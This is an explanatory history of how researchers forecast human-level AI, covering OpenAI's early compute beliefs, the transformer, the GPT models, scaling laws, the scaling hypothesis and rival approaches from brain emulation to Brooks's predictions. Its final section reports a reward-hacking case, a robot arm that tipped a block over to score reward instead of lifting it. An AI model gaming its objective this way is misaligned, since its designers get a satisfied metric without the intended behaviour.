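In April 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. They found that one of the 4,096 numbers the network carried from one character to the next, the "sentiment neuron", tracked whether the review was positive or negative. A simple classifier built on the network's numbers scored 91.8% on a standard test of sentiment in film reviews, against a previous best of 90.2%. When the researchers fixed the sentiment neuron at a high or low value, the network generated favourable or unfavourable reviews.

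A reviewer who has complained for three sentences will probably complain again in the fourth, so a network that keeps track of the reviewer's opinion makes better predictions. Predicting text had therefore taught the network something about meaning, a small example of an idea that later became central. But the network was trained only on product reviews, where opinion matters unusually often, and it did less well on other kinds of text.

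That December, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They found a power law in each, meaning that each doubling of the data cut the error by the same percentage. Better designs lowered the error but did not seem to change the rate at which it fell. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) cites this work for the finding that deep learning often improves predictably with model size, data and compute. Sutskever had claimed that bigger networks would succeed, and with a measured curve a laboratory could estimate how much better a network would get before paying for the improvement.

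### What OpenAI's founders expected

OpenAI's founders changed their minds about compute between 2016 and 2017. The evidence is unusually good because a lawsuit between the company and Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, made their emails public. OpenAI (2024) published many of them to support its side, so the selection is partial, but the emails have dates and the writers did not know how things would turn out.

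In February 2016 Musk wrote that he was surprised AI researchers were taking so long to work out how machines could form concepts. Sutskever replied that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". He said computers might also be too slow, but he couldn't tell. He thought large clusters of computers were well worth having but mattered less than talented people. He listed several unsolved problems, including learning without labels and applying old skills to new tasks, and added that AI was "doing pretty badly with language right now".

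By June 2017, Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. A large cluster had previously let a laboratory run many small experiments at once, which he thought was no great advantage. New software let hundreds of chips work on a single experiment, which could then be a hundred times larger than one machine could run in about the same time. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 already used thousands of processor cores for one experiment, and it improved as the researchers added more. OpenAI later wrote that it realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of compute and billions of dollars a year.

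Sutskever set out a timetable for AGI on 12 July 2017. He thought that neural networks had always been the right idea but had lacked fast enough hardware. AI breakthroughs had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments, so hardware speed limited what they could discover. He expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, a gain of at least 10,000-fold. In as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might have enough compute for AGI, "given the right algorithm". Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years, which put AGI between 2023 and 2025. He also thought that it would need less than $10 billion of hardware.

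He expected the algorithm to come from experiments in a "competitive multiagent simulation", a virtual world in which agents improve by competing with one another, rather than from predicting text. In June he had called self-play a key path to AGI, because opponents who improve together always give each other a challenge of the right difficulty. Greg Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that AlphaGo and the Dota project had validated this path. So OpenAI's leaders believed in scale before they believed in language models, and their plan at this point had more in common with DeepMind's.

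Opinions varied about how far compute alone would go. In July 2017, Sutskever still listed missing ideas, such as how to build curious systems and how to get a machine to find underlying causes as a scientist does. Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that he suspected computing power was necessary "and possibly even sufficient" for AGI, because the main algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. Musk concluded that OpenAI's budget was too small to compete with Google. He left the board in February 2018, and that December he told the others to raise billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it".

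Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI until 2020 and now runs its competitor Anthropic, says he wrote an internal memo in this period called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The public knows it only from his later descriptions. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it held clever techniques to matter very little. He thought it listed seven things that did matter:

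- the amount of compute
- the amount of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a training goal that keeps giving useful feedback as the system improves, such as predicting text or collecting reward
- two measures, which he described together, for keeping the calculations numerically stable

Amodei dates the memo to 2017 but also remembers that GPT-1 had just come out, which happened in June 2018. In the same interview he recalled that when he first saw language models improve with scale, in 2019, he gave the idea about even odds. At a Council on Foreign Relations event he said that he and a group of colleagues had been among the first to recognise scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. These recollections suggest that he first believed in scale generally, and came to believe in language models specifically over the next two years. Without the memo's text, nobody can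 check how much of the later view was already in it.

### How the transformer works

The translation system of 2014 encoded each sentence as one list of numbers and tended to lose track of distant words. Researchers soon added "attention", which let the network look back at any word of the original while it wrote the translation. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) explains that information no longer had to fade away. Vaswani and colleagues then removed the recurrent network and relied on attention alone. They also let the words of a sentence attend to each other, so the network's representation of "it", for instance, can include information from the noun that "it" stands for.

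The network represents each word as a list of numbers. (In practice it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) From this list it calculates three more, using three tables of parameters that it learns in training. The *query* describes the kind of information that would help to interpret the word. The *key* describes the kind of information the word can supply to others, and the *value* is that information. Attention compares every query with every key, then mixes the values according to how well they match:

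Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*.

*Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, one row per word, and *d* is the length of a key. The product *QK*ᵀ contains a score for each pair of words, found by multiplying one word's query and the other's key number by number and adding up the results. Scores tend to grow with *d*, and very large scores make training difficult, so the network divides them by √*d*. The softmax function then turns the scores for each word into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

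In the sentence "Ann hurt herself", with invented numbers and *d* = 4, the query for "herself" might be (2, 0, 1, 0) and the key for "Ann" (1, 3, 2, 0). Their score is 2×1 + 0×3 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 4, and dividing by √4 gives 2.

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 3, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 67% | (3, 0) |
| hurt | (1, 1, 0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 24% | (0, 3) |
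| herself | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 9% | (0, 0) |

The result for "herself" is 0.67 × (3, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 3) + 0.09 × (0, 0), or about (2.0, 0.7). Most of it comes from "Ann". The network adds this to its representation of "herself", which now contains information about who got hurt.

The original transformer did this with eight sets of queries, keys and values at once, called heads, each of which could pick up different relationships. A small ordinary network then processed each word separately, and the model repeated both steps over six layers. Attention by itself ignores word order and would treat "Ann hurt Bob" and "Bob hurt Ann" alike, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position.

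The transformer's main advantage for scaling is that it trains faster. A recurrent network works through a text one word at a time, so a passage of 1,000 words takes at least 1,000 steps in a row, however many chips are available. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that calculating a transformer's attention weights involves no sequential processing. A graphics chip can compute all the scores together as one large multiplication, the kind of work it does best. Because the complete text is available during training, the network can be trained to predict every word at once, with a mask that hides later words. It loses this advantage when it generates text, since each new word depends on the one before.

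Attention also connects distant words directly, whereas in a recurrent network, information from the first word of a passage has to be preserved through every step to the last. But comparing every pair of words takes a lot of computation in long texts. If a text has *n* words and each representation has *m* numbers, an attention layer takes roughly *n*² × *m* operations and a recurrent layer *n* × *m*². With *m* = 512, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a 50-word sentence, the same number for 512 words, and about twice as many for 1,000.

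On English-to-German translation, the larger version, with 213 million parameters, scored 28.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. The best previous result was 26.36, from a group of networks that together had used more than three times the compute. Vaswani and colleagues trained this version in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. They presented the transformer as a model for translation, tested it on one other task (analysing grammar) and hoped to try it on images, audio and video. They observed that bigger versions translated better, but did not discuss general intelligence in the paper.

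### GPT-1 and GPT-2

At OpenAI, Radford and others combined the transformer with the lesson of the sentiment neuron. They kept only the half of the transformer that generates text, trained it to predict the next token, and called the result a generative pre-trained transformer, or GPT.

GPT-1, released in June 2018, had 117 million parameters and was trained on about 7,000 unpublished books. The researchers then gave it a little extra training on labelled examples for each task, such as answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. It beat the best previous systems on nine of twelve tasks, though most of those systems had been designed specifically for the task. Its novelty was that one pretrained network could serve as the starting point for so many different tasks.

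GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many. Its training text came from web pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, where each link had earned at least three votes of approval. This was an easy way to find pages that somebody had considered worth reading. GPT-2 could attempt tasks without training on labelled examples. To get a summary, for instance, the researchers added "TL;DR:", internet slang that often comes before a summary, to the end of an article and let the network continue. The results were crude, and by one measure the summaries barely beat three random sentences from the article. But the network could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject, which earlier systems could not.

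Amodei told Patel that GPT-2 generalized better than GPT-1 because its training text was more varied. GPT-1's books covered a narrow range, so getting better at predicting them did not help much with other kinds of writing. After training on a broad sample of the web, GPT-2 began to pick up patterns that nobody had taught it. Given a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it could continue the list with prices that were roughly sensible but not very accurate. This too is a recollection from years later, but it fits what the GPT-2 researchers reported at the time.

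Language was still only one of OpenAI's interests. In December 2018, two months before GPT-2, co-founder Sam Altman sent Musk an update that began with Dota and robot hands. Altman then reported fast progress on language and said he hoped to produce short stories and "a good dialogue bot" within a year.

### The scaling law

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how much transformers gain from size, data and compute. They trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. For each network they recorded the loss, its average prediction error on text it had not seen.

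The loss on a single token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 10% gives a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.30, 50% gives 0.69, and 100% gives zero.

Kaplan and colleagues found three power laws. Each holds when the other two quantities are not holding the network back:

- *L* ∝ *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of parameters
- *L* ∝ *D*^(−0.095), where *D* is the number of training tokens
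- *L* ∝ *C*^(−0.050), where *C* is the compute, spent as efficiently as possible

Ten times more compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.89, a fall of about 11%. The table applies this to a network that starts with a loss of 2.30. The last column gives the probability equivalent to the average loss.

| Compute | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 10% |
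| 10 times | 2.05 | 13% |
| 100 times | 1.83 | 16% |
| 1,000 times | 1.63 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.15 | 32% |

Halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. A sceptic could fairly call this diminishing returns, but supporters cared more about the trend's regularity. It held over eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of flattening at the upper end, so a laboratory could use small training runs to predict the loss of a much larger one. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and a later revision of the law added a constant for this.

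The details of a transformer's design had surprisingly little effect. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. However, Kaplan and colleagues found that recurrent networks matched transformers only on tokens near the start of a passage and fell behind on later ones, where there was more earlier text to use. Scaling up the language networks of 2016, which were mostly recurrent, would therefore probably have brought smaller gains.

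Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most additional compute to train larger networks, because these learned more from each token. They estimated that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to *C*^0.73, where *C* is compute, so ten times more compute should go into a network 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. Other researchers later revised the advice heavily in favour of data.

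### GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and a largely similar design. It trained on about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, its training took

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP,

or more than 600,000 times the compute behind AlexNet. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reported that the loss had continued along the predicted curve with only small deviations.

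GPT-3's new ability was to learn a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, it would usually continue with the French for the fourth. GPT-1 had needed extra training for every task, and GPT-2 had been poor at most tasks without it. With some examples, GPT-3 answered nearly every two-digit addition correctly and about 80% of three-digit ones. A 13-billion-parameter version got only about half of the two-digit sums right, so arithmetic had improved abruptly between the two versions even though the loss had fallen smoothly.

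Many researchers were unimpressed by GPT-3. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which gwern wrote two years later, recalls "much scoffing" at the waste of training such a huge model for moderate gains on standard tests. Opinion shifted within months as people tried the model. By 2022, in gwern's account, critics had moved from calling the result disappointing to calling it obvious, though gwern still considered scaling a minority position among deep learning researchers. Gwern strongly supported scaling and had an interest in portraying critics as slow to learn, but the cool reception does suggest that few people had confidently expected what GPT-3 could do.

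### The scaling hypothesis

Kaplan's law predicts a network's loss, not whether a lower loss will produce human-level AI. Gwern argued that it would in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a response to GPT-3 in 2020. According to the hypothesis, neural networks that absorb more data and compute generalise better and gain new abilities as the problems they face get harder. Gwern admitted expecting diminishing returns from such a large model, and took their absence as strong evidence for the hypothesis. GPT-3 was also cheap compared with what governments and large companies spend on other projects, which left plenty of room to continue scaling.

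The reasoning runs as follows:

1. People's writing reflects what they know and how they think, so predicting it well requires some model of both.
2. A network first learns whatever reduces its loss most cheaply. It picks up which letters and words are common, then grammar, then a great many facts.
3. Once it has learned these, the errors that remain are increasingly ones that only understanding can fix.
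4. Larger networks keep lowering the loss, so at some point they must acquire that understanding.

A network might have to complete the passage "Ann put her keys in the drawer and went out. Bob moved them to the shelf. When Ann came back, she looked for them in the …" Word frequencies and grammar allow either "drawer" or "shelf". To predict "drawer" reliably, the network has to keep track of Ann's false belief about where the keys are. A network that could predict every passage of this kind, including those in proofs, legal arguments and reports of experiments, would be doing much of what people mean by thinking.

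The third step is the weakest, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens don't take much thought to predict. Suppose that only one token in 10,000 depends on keeping track of what someone believes, and that learning to do this raises the probability the network gives those tokens from 10% to 90%. The loss on each of them falls by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, but the average falls by only about 0.0002. In the table above, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the average by 0.25, over a thousand times as much. A network could achieve that larger drop by memorising more names, dates and turns of phrase, without getting any better at keeping track of beliefs.

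Gwern made a similar point in 2022 about why such networks learn facts long before they learn to reason. Learning facts reduces the loss a great deal, while reasoning helps to predict the next token only "once in a great while, subtly". Supporters can take this as a reason to be patient, since reasoning would arrive once the easier gains had run out. But the scaling law doesn't show when reasoning would arrive, or whether the money or the text would run out first. The law also applies only to text like the training text, and a network could predict what people have written without being able to carry out a long project or discover something new.

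So in 2020 the case for scaling rested on a well-measured law for the loss and a less certain inference that lower loss would bring greater ability. Results such as GPT-3's arithmetic supported the inference by showing that new abilities appeared as networks grew, though nobody had predicted which abilities would appear or at what size.

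## Other proposed routes, and researchers who expected a long wait

The case for scaling depended on a network learning to think by predicting text. Some researchers hoped to avoid that step by copying a brain that already thinks. Others wanted to design the parts of a mind by hand, or to give machines the kinds of knowledge that seem to help children learn quickly. Several prominent roboticists and machine learning researchers thought no known method was close to producing human-level AI.

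### Whole brain emulation

*Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes the goal as software that models a particular brain so closely that it behaves in essentially the same way. Its builders would need to know how neurons work, but they wouldn't necessarily need to understand intelligence.

After a workshop in Oxford in 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a roadmap with three stages:

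1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
2. **Model.** Software follows every neuron from slice to slice, finds its connections, and assigns it equations for how it responds to signals.
3. **Simulate.** A computer runs all the equations together and connects the result to a real or virtual body.

In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a scan of one cubic millimetre of human cortex that took up 1,400 terabytes. At the same resolution, a scan of a whole brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes.

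The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ operations per second if each neuron can be a simple unit that sends pulses, and 10²² if the simulation has to include the electrical activity inside each neuron. They expected $1 million to buy the lower amount by about 2019 and the higher by about 2033. The 2019 forecast was too optimistic. Frontier, the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test, did so in 2022 and cost roughly $600 million. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom inferred from the roadmap that all the necessary technology might exist around the middle of the century, with a wide margin of error.

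The economist Robin Hanson, who had contributed to the roadmap, based his 2016 book *The Age of Em* on the assumption that emulations, or "ems", would arrive before any other human-level AI, within roughly a century. He had asked AI experts he met how far their own specialities had come towards human ability in the past 20 years. A typical answer was 5–10% of the way. At that rate the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, leaving plenty of time for emulation to come first. But Hanson had asked only a handful of people, and most of them answered before deep learning had changed their fields.

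The neuroscientist Henry Markram was much bolder, saying in 2009 that a human brain could be built within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project for about €1 billion in planned funding over a decade. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management, and the project turned towards research tools and databases. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

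Brain mapping has made steadier progress. In October 2024 an international team published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons, and by 2026 nobody had mapped even a whole mouse brain. Simulations can be much larger than maps because they don't have to copy an individual brain. In 2013 a Japanese supercomputer simulated 1.73 billion neurons with random connections, taking 40 minutes for each second of activity. In 2025 a team led by the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons. The team used general data on cell types and connections, so the simulation did not reproduce any particular mouse's cortex.

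A wiring map may also leave out the most important information. Electron microscope images show which neurons connect, but they are a poor guide to how strongly one neuron affects another or how that changes with experience. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and by 2017 biologists had known its wiring for about thirty years. Yet Brooks (2017) pointed out that OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm, was by its own account not yet halfway to its goal. More encouragingly, a simple model built from the fly's wiring correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in the fly's response to the taste of sugar, though this is still far from a simulated fly that behaves like a real one.

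### OpenCog and hand-designed minds

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, thought that existing algorithms, combined well, could produce human-level AI. He and his colleagues started the open-source project OpenCog in 2008. Its programs share one memory, a network of linked facts and procedures, each with numbers for its certainty and current importance. One program draws conclusions using probabilities, another evolves small procedures by trial and error, and a third allocates the system's attention.

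Goertzel expected the programs to help one another whenever one of them had too many possibilities to consider, a benefit he called "cognitive synergy". Suppose a household robot has to find some lost keys. Its logic program could draw millions of conclusions from the robot's stored facts about the house, nearly all of them useless. The attention program narrows these facts down to those about keys and rooms, a pattern-finding program detects that the keys are usually near the door, and the logic program uses both results to plan a search.

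Goertzel gave a 2006 talk the title *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)*. His forecast is hard to test because it depended on a serious effort, and he never had the money he considered necessary. Still, OpenCog had produced nothing close to human-level AI by 2016, or by 2026, when its developers were rebuilding it as a new system called Hyperon. OpenCog's programs needed facts and concepts to work on, and extracting them from ordinary images and language was an unsolved problem. Neural networks made far more progress on that problem by learning from data.

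### Learning causal models and programs

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, distinguished recognising patterns from building models. A pattern recogniser learns which features go with which label or reward. A model-builder learns what causes what, and can therefore explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. They thought people could do this from little experience because of several abilities that the AI systems of the time mostly lacked:

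- **Intuitive physics.** Infants already expect objects to be solid and to keep existing.
- **Intuitive psychology.** A child watching someone play a new game assumes that the player has goals, and so can tell which objects are good or bad.
- **Compositionality.** People build new ideas by recombining familiar parts.
- **Learning to learn.** Experience with earlier tasks makes new ones easier.

Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's DQN had played it badly. The scores in the table are percentages of the professional tester's average after about two hours of practice.

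| Player | Playing time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | none | 1.5% |
| DQN | 924 hours | under 10% |
| Improved DQN | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| Improved DQN | 116 hours | 19% |
| Improved DQN | 231 hours | 46% |
| Tomer Ullman, co-author | about 5 minutes | 81% |
| Tomer Ullman | about 15 minutes | 180% |
| Joshua Tenenbaum, co-author | about 5 minutes | 94% |
| Joshua Tenenbaum | up to 20 minutes | 155% |

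The improved version reached 83% by the end of its training, and another variant reached 96%. The human results are informal. Ullman and Tenenbaum each watched two minutes of expert play beforehand, and the table gives single games. But the gap is so wide that better measurements would hardly close it. People can also take on a new goal immediately, such as beating a friend by as little as possible, whereas DQN would need retraining.

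A reviewer objected that people bring years of experience to the game, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that their point was that machines needed some way to acquire such knowledge and apply it to new tasks.

Lake and Tenenbaum had already built a program that learned a new handwritten character from one example. It treats the character as the result of a short drawing program, made of pen strokes and the relations between them, and looks for the drawing program that best explains the image:

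P(program | image) ∝ P(image | program) × P(program).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image of a cross has two possible explanations. Two straight strokes have a prior probability of 0.2 and would produce the image 50% of the time, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A single line that doubles back on itself has a prior of 0.01 and would produce the image 80% of the time, which gives 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The two-stroke program therefore has a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.008), or about 93%. The system learns the priors from other alphabets. In a test published in 2015, it saw one example of a character from the Omniglot collection and had to find the same character among 20 images. Its error rate was 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a standard deep network.

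Lake and colleagues gave no date for human-level AI. Their description of what was missing has held up better than their preferred way of supplying it. EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learns a model of each game and plans with it, beat the human reference score at the median across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples because of what it had learned from text. In both cases a neural network learned what it needed, without programmers building in physics or psychology. Lake and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that future networks might acquire such abilities from experience with related tasks.

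The idea is still influential. According to Transformer, several companies are working on "world models", which predict how one action leads to another, and their supporters suspect that language models need a better grasp of cause and effect. Yann LeCun, who founded one of these companies, doubts that scaling language models will be enough.

### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had led Google's deep learning project before becoming chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, thought human-level AI was a long way off because of the gap between human and machine learning. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that reaching human-level AI would take "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He said that systems for translating between English and Chinese had processed nearly all the texts available in both languages, far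 more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

In the same interview, Ng compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars. He thought evil AI might become a real problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but saw no productive way to work on it yet. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports the shorter version he gave at a conference on 9 March 2016, just after AlphaGo's first win against Lee Sedol: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He was more worried about jobs, and expected AI to start replacing some within a couple of years.

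Ng's remark combines a forecast with a claim about what research is useful. Some work on the dangers of human-level AI might be worth starting early even if the technology were a century away. If Ng was right that nobody could do anything useful yet, that would be a reason to wait even if human-level AI were only 20 years away.

His translation example shows that machines learned inefficiently, but not that they had to learn as people do to reach human results. Later networks translated much better, though they were still trained on far more text than any person reads. Pretraining also let them learn from text in a single language, so they no longer depended on the limited supply of translated texts.

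Ng has shortened his estimate. In an undated Stanford News interview, *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he said general intelligence might take hundreds or thousands of years. *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in February 2026 he called it closer than before but "many decades away". By AGI he meant a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis. He accused some businesses of using easier definitions.

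### Rodney Brooks's reasons

Brooks, the roboticist who later objected to Sutton's bitter lesson, gave the most detailed case for a long wait in his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. He had no doubt that human-level AI was possible in principle, but wondered whether people were clever enough to build it. He had in mind a machine that lives in the world as an animal does, with a continuing existence of its own. He thought research on this was stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense as fifty years earlier.

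Several of the "sins" are errors in judging how fast AI will improve. One is confusing performance with competence. If a person describes a photograph as "people playing Frisbee in a park", we can assume they know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that people don't eat Frisbees. A program may produce the same caption without having either piece of knowledge.

Another is to extrapolate exponential growth. The storage on Apple's iPod grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, roughly doubling every year. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but customers had no use for that much. Brooks warned, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2024), that exponential trends "can collapse suddenly when a physical limit is hit" or when continuing no longer pays. He also pointed out that no law governs how often advances like deep learning will happen.

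Brooks called a third error "imagining magic". If someone showed Isaac Newton a smartphone, he would not know its limits and might suppose that it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thought people made the same mistake when they assumed a future AI would have unlimited powers. This is a good objection to claims that no evidence could refute, but it doesn't show how soon an AI with more limited powers might arrive.

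Brooks also wrote in the essay that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and he concluded that programs that improve AI were a long way off. That assessment aged badly. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recognised real progress in coding assistants, though he considered programming a narrow use.

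### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks (2018) published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. For many, he predicted that the event would not happen before a given year. The table gives some of those on AI, with the assessments from his January 2026 scorecard and a later update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

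| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023–2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | Correct: no plausible demonstration yet |
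| An AI with a continuing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people's existence as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks's prediction about package-delivery robots has clearly held up. Such robots were a popular idea in 2018, and a 2019 promotional film showed a humanoid robot delivering a package. Seven years later, Brooks saw little real progress and expected the wait to be much longer than he had predicted.

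Brooks's prediction about the conversational agent clearly failed. It was too optimistic, which is surprising given his reputation as a pessimist. He accepted that ChatGPT had solved half the problem by avoiding repetitive patterns, but he thought language models still lacked a lasting memory of events and probably also needed to keep learning from them.

His success with the "next big thing" is less clear. He got the year right and correctly predicted that somebody would already have published the key idea, which turned out to be the transformer. But he had specified something *beyond* deep learning, and in his own scorecard he describes language models as built on deep networks. He also admitted that in 2018 he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

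Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well but had been slightly too optimistic overall. The format helped him, because a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" fails only if the event happens before then. The predictions closest to human-level AI are also mostly about robots. A program that did most office work but had no body and no continuing existence would contradict none of them.

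## Whether general ability comes first from reward or from prediction

Two of these camps used the same kind of neural network but disagreed about how to train it. Supporters of reinforcement learning expected an agent in a rich enough world to learn perception, planning and perhaps language, because each helps it collect reward. Others expected a network to learn most of what it knows by predicting data, and to need reward only for final adjustments. Most people on both sides thought a complete system would use both reward and prediction, so they disagreed mainly about which would produce general ability.

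### LeCun's cake

LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave the best-known version of the case for prediction at a conference in December 2016. He compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, as the bulk of the cake and learning from human labels as the icing. He added that "the cherry on the cake is reinforcement learning" (quoted in Synced, 2019). In 2019 he changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised", meaning that the answers used in training come from the data itself.

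The joke rests on how much information a machine gets from each kind of training. In *A Path to AI*, a set of slides from the following month, LeCun (2017) estimated that a machine gets a few bits on some trials from reward, 10 to 10,000 bits per example from human labels, and millions of bits from predicting video. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

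The same comparison works for text. Suppose a network attempts a maths problem in 1,000 tokens and then learns only whether its answer was right. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the result gives it on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, on average. When the network succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the average is only about 0.01 bits, because failure is nearly certain. If the network instead practises predicting a written solution of 1,000 tokens, and typically gives the correct next token a probability of 10%, each token provides log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and the whole solution about 3,300.

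A signal with more bits is not always more useful. Many of those 3,300 bits concern the writer's choice of words, while the single bit of reward shows whether the answer is right. LeCun also warned in his slides that the bits from prediction are unreliable. And a program can sometimes turn a rare reward into plentiful feedback. AlphaGo Zero did this by using search to set a target for every move, which was possible only because it had the exact rules of Go.

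LeCun borrowed a second argument from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so if experience has to set all the connections, each second must supply about 100,000 pieces of information. Occasional rewards are too infrequent to supply that much, but the senses can. The argument's weak point is its assumption that experience sets nearly all the connections. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy pointed out that a zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth, an ability that evolution must have built in.

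LeCun was thinking mainly of video, where prediction was going badly. If a falling pen might land to the left or the right, a network trained to minimise its error predicts the average of the two, which is a blur. Text avoids this problem because a network can give each token in a fixed list its own probability of coming next. The predictive learning that LeCun had called the cake turned out to be prediction of text, which his slides had mentioned only in passing.

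### Irpan's complaint and the price of practice

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) made the practical case against starting with reward. Alex Irpan was working on reinforcement learning for robots at Google, so the criticism came from inside the field. He first complained that the methods needed too much experience. Rainbow, an improved version of DeepMind's DQN, took about 18 million frames to match the human reference score on the median Atari game. That is about 83 hours of play at 60 frames a second, for games most people pick up within minutes. The original DQN had not reached that score after 200 million frames. Irpan estimated that simulated figures took roughly 6,400 processor-hours to learn to run over obstacles.

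The results were also fragile. Irpan trained a program ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, changing only the random starting numbers, and three runs failed. Programs could also earn their reward without doing the intended task. Researchers who wanted a robot arm to pick up a red block rewarded it for the height of the block's bottom face, and the arm learned to tip the block over instead. Skills rarely carried over, even to a new opponent. Agents that had learned laser tag by playing each other did badly against agents from another run of the same training.

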